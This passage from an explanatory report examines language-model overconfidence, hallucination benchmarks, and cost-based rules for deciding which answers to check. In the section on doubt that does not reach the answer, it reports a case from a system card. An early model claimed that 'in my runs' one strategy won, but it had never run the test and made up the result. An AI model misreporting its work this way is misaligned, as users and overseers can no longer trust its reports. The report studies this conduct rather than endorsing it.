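| Gemini 3.1 Pro | First | 55% | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | First | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Newer models score much higher. At the test's launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The best score it reported was 33 in the spring of 2026 and 44, by GPT-6 Astra, just before the test changed in October. The best score on the current version is 54. That version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 44 to 54 may understate the progress.

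Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but about five times as many wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get about 680 right and 220 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 590 right and 50 wrong and leave most of the rest open. If a wrong answer cost nine points, as it would at a threshold of 90%, Claude Fable 5.1's score would be about −130 and Gemini 4 Carbon's about +17. (A model that knew of the larger penalty might decline more often.)

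A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current version, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, but it is a very small model that presumably declined almost everything. Like the imaginary model that always reports the same confidence, such a model avoids false claims without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

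Progress has also been uneven within one company's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 57 on the public questions of the same test, without web search. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

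Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same network with different safeguards, yet Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a net score of only 43 on the first version of the test. The choice of questions probably does not explain the difference, because scores on the public and private questions of the current version were almost identical across 86 models. Fable 5.1 sends some questions on biology and computer security to older Claude models, which may explain part of it. The two organizations may also have used different settings or graders. A gap of a few points between two models in different reports is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them.

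#### Doubt that does not reach the answer

The same system card describes a confident claim that conflicted with the model's internal state. In a coding conversation where it could not run programs, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a game's computer opponent and reported that "in my runs" the second won decisively. Anthropic examined the false report with a tool that translates the network's internal values into ordinary language. The translation at those words indicated that the model had never run the test and was making up the result.

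This is a single case from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, and the translations may contain errors. But it fits Huang and colleagues' finding that hidden states separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones better than token confidence did. Some commercial models may contain information about an error that their answers leave out.

### Repeating easy questions

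Much high-precision work consists of easy steps that have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on such steps. The 544 prompts include counting objects in a picture, naming the colours of certain letters on a neon sign and following rules for rearranging symbols. They form 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

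The test does not ask for confidence. It measures how often a model gets a question right on a single try, whether it succeeds at least once within a group, and whether it succeeds consistently across repeated tries and variants. The results for the five best models were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in a group | 100% |
| Consistent success across tries and variants | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

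Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the best of these, with 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Probability alone would explain much of the drop. If each try has an independent 97% chance of success, four tries will all succeed only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The same multiplication applies to a tax return or dose calculation with many steps, where a single failure can spoil the result.

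The 100% figure is more encouraging for anyone who looks for errors by repeating a question. The best models never failed an entire group, so many of their errors probably vary between attempts and would show up as disagreement. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for confident factual errors, most of which Mistral-7B repeated unchanged when asked again. Mistakes in an easy procedure may be less stable than factual errors. But a model can succeed once in a group and still get another variant wrong every time, and repeating that variant would not reveal the error.

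The prompts are harder for models than easy tasks usually are, because each original question was included only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. Only 12 of the prompts cover ordinary arithmetic, so the results are better evidence about reading numbers from a picture or chart than about adding them up.

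### Economics, medicine and law

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an economics study, examined confidence more directly by giving 38 models the same graduate exam problems in five rounds. Some versions of the problems contained a red herring. The study measured consistency as (5 − a)/5, where a is the number of times a model changed its answer. A model that answers A, A, B, B and B has changed once and scores 0.8. Because five rounds allow at most four changes, the lowest possible score is 0.2.

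| Version of the problem | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answer only | 55.2% | 0.860 |
| With red herring, answer only | 43.6% | 0.867 |
| Ordinary, with explanation | 62.2% | 0.878 |

The red herring lowered accuracy by almost 12 percentage points but left consistency almost unchanged. The models must have repeated their wrong answers about as consistently as their right ones. Someone who repeated each question five times and trusted the answers that stayed the same would have had no sign that the problems had become harder. Each figure covers more than 11,000 responses, so the fall in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

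Asking for an explanation improved accuracy on ordinary problems but did not reduce the effect of the red herring. The overall average of 52.5% across all 45,402 responses implies an accuracy of about 49% on problems with both a red herring and a request for an explanation. The red herring therefore lowered accuracy by about 13 points, roughly as much as it did without explanations.

The explanations were also a poor guide to correctness. On the ordinary problems, 85.9% of the explanations were coherent but only 57.9% had correct reasoning, so at least 28% were coherent but had faulty reasoning. An accountant who accepts a calculation because its steps read well could likewise be accepting faulty reasoning.

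The gap between consistency and accuracy is not a calibration error, because consistency is not a probability. The models' accuracy on the ordinary problems ranged from 27.4% to 83.4%, and the averages above may hide some models whose consistency did fall. An exam also differs from professional work, where people can look things up and ask for missing details.

The 2023 study of medical licensing exam questions found only a small gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy. But it measured confidence using token probabilities for a fixed list of options, and a doctor who asks for a dose gets neither the probabilities nor the list. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention wrong dosages and invented court cases, which show that dangerous errors occur, but not how often a model is wrong when it states 95% confidence.

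Newer tests of legal work also focus on errors. Artificial Analysis runs one with 120 tasks from 24 practice areas, based on a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey. Graders compare each document with the source material, and a document that contains a serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This standard suits high-precision work, but a low grade does not show whether the model warned of possible errors.

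In a biology exercise, participants used Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest Claude model, to develop research proposals, which graders then assessed. According to the system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model was very capable at literature review and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated" about novelty and the importance of technical details. It tended to overestimate how new a small variation on existing work was. The exercise did not compare numerical confidence with outcomes, so "calibrated" here describes the graders' impression.

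The closest evidence for finance comes from the forecasting questions used by Qin and Andriushchenko, on which commercial models' 90% intervals contained the true value at most 79% of the time.

### Comparison with the controlled experiments

The results from commercial models are consistent with the controlled results. On Humanity's Last Exam, models' stated confidence is much higher than their accuracy justifies, and on AA-Omniscience most models answer many questions they should have declined. The economics study shows that agreement between repeated answers can remain high while accuracy falls. Huang and colleagues found the same problem among the most confident answers of open models.

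The sizes of the calibration errors are harder to compare. An RMS error of 50 points on Humanity's Last Exam is not directly comparable to the ECE of 0.11 to 0.42 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for finished open models on MMLU, because the Humanity's Last Exam questions are much harder and the two studies measured confidence differently. Average stated confidence allows a fairer comparison. It was usually between 86% and 100% for the small tuned models in the experiments by Leng and colleagues and by Damani and colleagues. It is estimated to be at most about 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, and at most 67% for the best-calibrated model near the top of the leaderboard. Some commercial models therefore seem less extreme than the small ones, though still overconfident.

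Bias towards a model's own output looks much weaker in Mythos 5.1 than in GPT-5.2, although the tests differ. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 stated 11.2 points more confidence in an answer when it was presented as its own. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade records of bad behaviour, telling it that they came from either a Claude model or another company's model. It graded the records only 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told they came from Claude. Grading conduct is a different task from estimating whether an answer is right, so this result doesn't rule out a larger bias in stated confidence.

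None of these tests can show how much of the overconfidence comes from preference tuning, because the companies don't release versions of a model from just before and just after that stage. According to Anthropic's system card, the company pays workers for "preference selection" and takes snapshots of a model at various points during training, but the factual results in the card all come from the final snapshot.

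Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro provide the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience hardly changed, at 56% and 55%, but wrong answers fell from 40% to 22% because the newer model declined to answer far more often. Additional knowledge can't explain this drop, so it probably came from training that affected when the model answers. The scores don't show whether that training used preferences, checked answers or both.

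## Deciding which answers to accept without a check

Someone who uses a language model for exact work has to decide which answers to check by hand, because checking them all uses up much of the time the model saves and checking none lets every error through. A road authority faces a similar choice when it uses a weather forecast to decide whether to pay to grit the roads tonight or save the money and risk accidents on ice. Meteorologists have a simple rule for such decisions, and it applies to a model's answers with little change.

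### The cost-loss rule

Richardson derives the rule, which goes back to work by Ångström in 1922, in *Predictability and economic value*. Let C be the cost of gritting and L the loss if ice forms on an untreated road. If the probability of ice is q, leaving the road untreated costs qL on average, so gritting is cheaper whenever q is greater than C/L.

For a model's answer, C is the cost of a check and L is the cost of an error. If the model's confidence p is accurate, the answer has a probability of 1 − p of being wrong. Accepting it unchecked is cheaper when

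(1 − p) × L < C, which means p > 1 − C/L

Suppose checking an answer costs an accountant $5, and an error in a tax return costs $1,000. The accountant should accept an answer unchecked only if the model's confidence in it exceeds 0.995. At a confidence of 0.99, an unchecked answer costs $10 on average, twice as much as the check.

The cost of a check is usually easy to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. The cost of an error matters just as much but is harder to estimate. If the accountant can say only that an error costs between $500 and $5,000, the threshold lies between 0.99 and 0.999.

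Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from real decisions, including 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft. Language model users with similar ratios would need thresholds between 0.875 and 0.99 for accepting answers without a check.

The rule also has to allow for errors that reviewers miss. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) includes the error rate r that remains after a review. A checked answer then costs C + rL on average, so accepting without a check is cheaper when p > 1 − r − C/L. If 0.2% of the accountant's checked answers are still wrong, the threshold falls from 0.995 to 0.993. If the remaining error rate is as high as the model's own, the check costs money without reducing errors. Lonkar recommends recording whether each review corrected an error,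 missed one or changed an answer that was already right.

When there is only time to check some of the answers, a more confident answer can be more urgent to check than a less confident one if an error in it would cost more. A 10% chance of a $100 error costs $10 on average, while a 2% chance of a $1,000 error costs $20. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also takes into account what each check costs and whether a reviewer could correct the error. A reviewer can't do much about an illegible receipt, even if the model probably misread it.

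### What overconfidence costs

The three imaginary models used earlier to explain scoring also show the effect of inaccurate confidence. They give the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right. Model A reports 0.9 for 50 answers and 0.5 for the rest, and both figures are accurate. Model B reports 0.99 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, and Model C reports 0.99 for every answer.

Suppose a check costs 20 and always catches an error, and an unnoticed error costs 100. The threshold is then 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. A user of model A accepts the 50 answers at 0.9, pays 500 for the five errors among them, and pays 1,000 to check the other 50. A user of B or C checks nothing, because every answer is above the threshold, and pays for all 30 errors.

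| Policy | Answers checked | Errors accepted | Total cost | Total cost after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A's confidence | 50 | 5 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Follow B's confidence | 0 | 30 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Follow C's confidence | 0 | 30 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Check everything | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Checking every answer costs 2,000, so a user of B or C would do better to check them all than to rely on the model's confidence. If preference tuning turns a model like A into one like B, its answers stay the same but the cost of using them doubles. Recalibration brings B's cost back down to 1,500. It lowers C's confidence to 0.7 on every answer, so a user who follows it would check them all.

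Richardson measures the value of a forecast by comparing its savings with those of a perfect forecast. Someone who knew which 30 answers were wrong would check only those, at a cost of 600, and save 1,400 compared with checking everything. Model A saves 500, or 36% of that. B and C each have a value of −71% before recalibration, and C's value is zero afterwards.

A user can also leave B's confidence unchanged and raise the threshold to 0.95, which again means checking the 50 weaker answers. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) compared the two approaches on real models and found that recalibration was not consistently better than choosing the threshold directly from labelled answers. In one comparison, a Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, and a check again cost a fifth as much as an error. The recalibrated policy accepted 77% of the answers, and 5.1% of those were wrong.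 If an error costs 100, the average cost per answer is 8.5 with the recalibrated policy, 8.6 with the directly chosen threshold and 20 with every answer checked. These figures also assume perfect checks.

### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

Another option is to tell the model how serious errors are and let it decide which answers to accept. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models as code reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model estimated the probability that a proposed change (a patch) would fail its tests, then accepted or rejected it. For each of 360 software issues, the study used one patch that had passed and one that had failed.

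In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one each carried a penalty of 1. In the other, the penalty for accepting a bad patch was 10, so the model should have rejected any patch with a failure probability of at least 1/11, or about 9%. The penalties don't affect whether a patch works, but the models' estimates of the failure probability differed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average between the two prompts. Much of this was ordinary variation, since the estimates also changed when the same prompt was repeated. Stating the penalties added 2 to 7 points beyond that variation, and the increase was clear for three of the four models. When the prompt included the 9% threshold, Mistral's model often repeated that figure as its estimate.

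The effect on decisions was larger. The table shows the average penalty per issue on the test set when the penalty for accepting a bad patch was 10. The penalty for rejecting both patches would have been 1.

| Model | Model's own decisions | Threshold applied by software to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 1.01 |
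| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 1.08 |

All four models did worse than rejecting every patch would have. Applying the threshold in software removed most of the excess cost, but only because it rejected almost every patch. None of the models was reliable enough to approve patches at this cost ratio. Half the patches in the test were bad, which may be a much higher share than in ordinary work. Still, the results suggest asking the model for its confidence first, without mentioning costs, and letting software decide whether to accept the patch.

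Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in benchmark questions, but a model may respond by changing its confidence estimate when it should change only its decision about whether to answer.

### Testing a model on its actual work

Benchmark questions differ from a user's own, so users have to measure the error rate above their threshold themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that stated confidence is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so the test has to use the same prompt as the work itself. A sound test has six steps:

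1. Draw cases at random from the actual work, and establish the right answers without using the model.
2. Fix the model version, the prompt and settings such as the temperature.
3. Choose the confidence threshold before looking at these cases.
4. Record each answer and its confidence before anyone grades it.
5. Grade the answers above the threshold, and report the error rate with an upper limit.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of work changes.

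Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe how to calculate the upper limit in step 5. At 95% confidence, it is the error rate at which a result as good as the one observed, or better, would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If a model makes no errors in n accepted answers, the limit e satisfies

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

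For 600 answers without an error, e is about 0.5%. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the limit is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had seen no deaths or complications in a series of operations. A surgeon with 60 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above 5%, but not one of 3%.

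Each error found in the test increases the number of accepted answers needed. The next table gives the approximate number needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below a given level.

| Highest acceptable error rate | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,290 |

These numbers include only accepted answers. The final Tulu 3 model gave 28% of its answers with a confidence above 0.95, so collecting 600 such answers would take about 2,140 questions, though only those 600 would need grading.

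A good model can easily fail a small test. A model with a true error rate of 0.4% meets a target of 0.5%, but it has only a 9% chance of giving 600 answers without an error. Even with a true error rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 55%. Testers should therefore plan for more than the minimum number of cases.

#### The average and the marginal answer

The average error rate of the accepted answers can be below the limit even when some of them should have been checked. Suppose the accountant accepts 500 answers with an error rate of 0.1% and another 100, just above the threshold, with an error rate of 2%. The average is 0.42%, below the limit of 0.5%. But the 100 weaker answers contain two errors on average, which cost $2,000, while checking them would cost $500. Testers with enough cases should therefore measure the error rate of answers just above the threshold separately.

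#### Choosing the threshold from the test

Trying several thresholds on the test cases and keeping the lowest one that meets the target can select a threshold that met it only by chance. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an exact example in which one such selection rule leads to an error rate above the target, even though the test cases and later cases come from the same source. Their own method proposes thresholds using one set of data and tests them on another.

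Dong and Shinnou's theorem accounts for the choice of threshold by requiring more confidence at each one. For the limits at ten thresholds to all hold with 95% confidence, each must hold with 99.5% confidence. If no accepted answer is wrong, establishing the limit then takes about 1,060 accepted answers, compared with 600 for a single threshold chosen in advance.

Dong and Shinnou measured how much sampled answers differed in meaning and accepted answers when the disagreement was below a threshold. With a target error rate of 5% on CommonsenseQA, they found an acceptable threshold for Llama-3.1-8B in all 100 random divisions of the data into calibration and test questions. The model was wrong on 27% of all the questions. They accepted its answers to 39% of the questions, and only 4.1% of those were wrong. For Vicuna-13B, they found an acceptable threshold in only 14 of the 100 divisions,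 and the error rate in those averaged 5.5%, slightly above the target. When acceptable thresholds are this rare, the few that are found may be due to luck. A company that keeps adjusting its prompt and retesting on the same cases also risks passing by luck.

The strictest target in these experiments was 5%, ten times the error rate that the accountant could accept.

### Related errors, rare cases and new questions

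The sample sizes above hold only if the cases are independent. Lonkar points out that pages from one document, or invoices from one supplier, often are not. Suppose a tester grades 600 figures from 60 invoices, and the model reads each invoice either entirely right or entirely wrong. The test then contains only 60 independent cases, so finding no errors shows that the error rate is below about 5%, not 0.5%. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't add independent cases either.

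Errors that share a cause also raise the risk of a very large loss. If a model has an independent 0.5% chance of error on each of 1,000 tax returns, it will get about five wrong. If it instead has a 0.5% chance of misunderstanding a rule that affects every return, the average is still five, but it will usually get none wrong and will occasionally get all 1,000 wrong. The cost-loss rule gives the same result in both cases because it is meant for users who care only about the long-run average. A firm that could not survive 1,000 wrong returns should check more than the rule suggests.

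Random samples also contain few rare cases. A type of invoice that makes up 1% of the work will supply only about six of 600 accepted answers. If all six are right, the error rate for that type could still be as high as 39%. Confident errors may also be most common in such cases. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, they were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month, not for the best-known subjects.

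The remedy is to draw extra samples of rare but important cases and report their results separately. Lonkar proposes separate limits for the fields where errors do the most damage, such as amounts, signs and account numbers, so that good results elsewhere can't offset failures there. For example, reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 adds only one digit and moves a comma but multiplies the payment by ten.

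A test result applies only to questions like those in the sample. A new supplier, a change in tax law or a model update can all make an old result invalid. One safeguard is to keep checking a small random share of the accepted answers, which takes little work and can reveal a rising error rate among answers that nobody would otherwise look at.

### When an outside check is cheap

As checks get cheaper, the model's confidence matters less. If a program can check an answer for one cent and an error costs $1,000, the confidence threshold for skipping the check is 0.99999. Checking everything is then simplest, and costs $10 for 1,000 answers. A calculator can check arithmetic, and a proof checker can check a formal proof.

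A program can check the amounts a model reads from a bank statement by recalculating the balance. One of the fictitious examples in Lonkar's paper shows a balance of 2,610,250, a payroll payment of 480,000 and a new balance of 2,130,250. If the model misses the minus sign on the payment, the calculated balance is 3,090,250, and the program can detect the mismatch however confident the model was.

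But an outside check only covers what it tests. A calculator doesn't detect that someone entered last year's tax rate, and a proof checker doesn't detect a formal statement that differs from the question someone meant to ask. The cost-loss rule still applies to whatever the check doesn't cover, using the error rate among answers that passed the check.

For citations, the outside check can be a search of publication records. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared language models with rule-based programs for detecting false citations. One program performed about as well as some of the language-model systems and cost a fraction of a cent per citation, while those systems cost several cents. False alarms limit the value of any such check when invented citations are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 citations are invented, and a program detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the real ones. It will flag 585 citations,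 of which only 90 are invented.

A model's review of its own answer can help, but it is not an outside check. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested such reviews by accepting the 80% of each model's answers with the highest confidence scores. On science questions, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters had an error rate of 36.9% with average token probability as the score and 27.1% with self-review. On questions about common misconceptions, self-review gave an error rate of 39.5%, while the total probability of the answer, which needs no review, gave 37.5%.

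A second model is more independent, but it may have learned the same mistakes. Kudum and colleagues combined each code reviewer's calibrated estimate with a failure score from Gemini 3.5 Flash. When accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one carried the same penalty, this lowered the average penalty by 0.07 per issue. When the penalty for accepting a bad patch was ten times as large, the combined system still rejected every patch.

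### How people use a model's confidence

In many workplaces, a person decides whether to trust an answer, perhaps with the help of a confidence figure, instead of a program applying a threshold. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, studied what kind of information helps people make that decision. They asked 272 people to judge from details such as age, education and working hours whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Four groups received predictions from an AI system that was right on 32 of the 40 cases, and a fifth group worked without it.

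| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction, with the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, with the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 80%, so a prediction without case-by-case information helped little. People can't tell from a single accuracy figure which predictions to reject.

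The researchers had also selected the AI's eight errors so that four came with high confidence and four with low confidence. Compared with showing only the prediction, showing the AI's confidence lowered the odds that people would follow a low-confidence error by 39%, but nearly tripled the odds that they would follow a high-confidence one. Showing its accuracy on similar people lowered the odds by 45% for low-confidence errors and nearly doubled them for high-confidence errors. The differences between the effects of the two kinds of information were not statistically significant.

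In the original figures, when the AI was wrong but confident, showing people its accuracy on similar cases made them more likely to follow the wrong prediction than showing them the prediction alone. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), which presents these results to physicians, nevertheless describes this information as especially valuable in those cases. The original participants were not physicians, and the AI was a simple statistical classifier, not a language model.

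The result still matters for preference-tuned models, which tend to make more confident errors. Showing their uncorrected confidence could make people accept more of those errors. One advantage of showing accuracy on similar past cases is that it comes from graded answers rather than the model's own estimate. But it also misleads people when the current case is unlike the earlier ones.

People may also ignore good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of a difficult task right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the answers of an AI that they knew to be about 76% accurate. Adding explanations did not help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong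 ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

A program that applies the cost-loss rule avoids some of these problems because it sends every answer below the threshold to a reviewer. But the model's confidence may still influence the reviewer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Reviewers who see "94%" beside a figure may check it less carefully, so it may be safer to show them the confidence only after they have finished.
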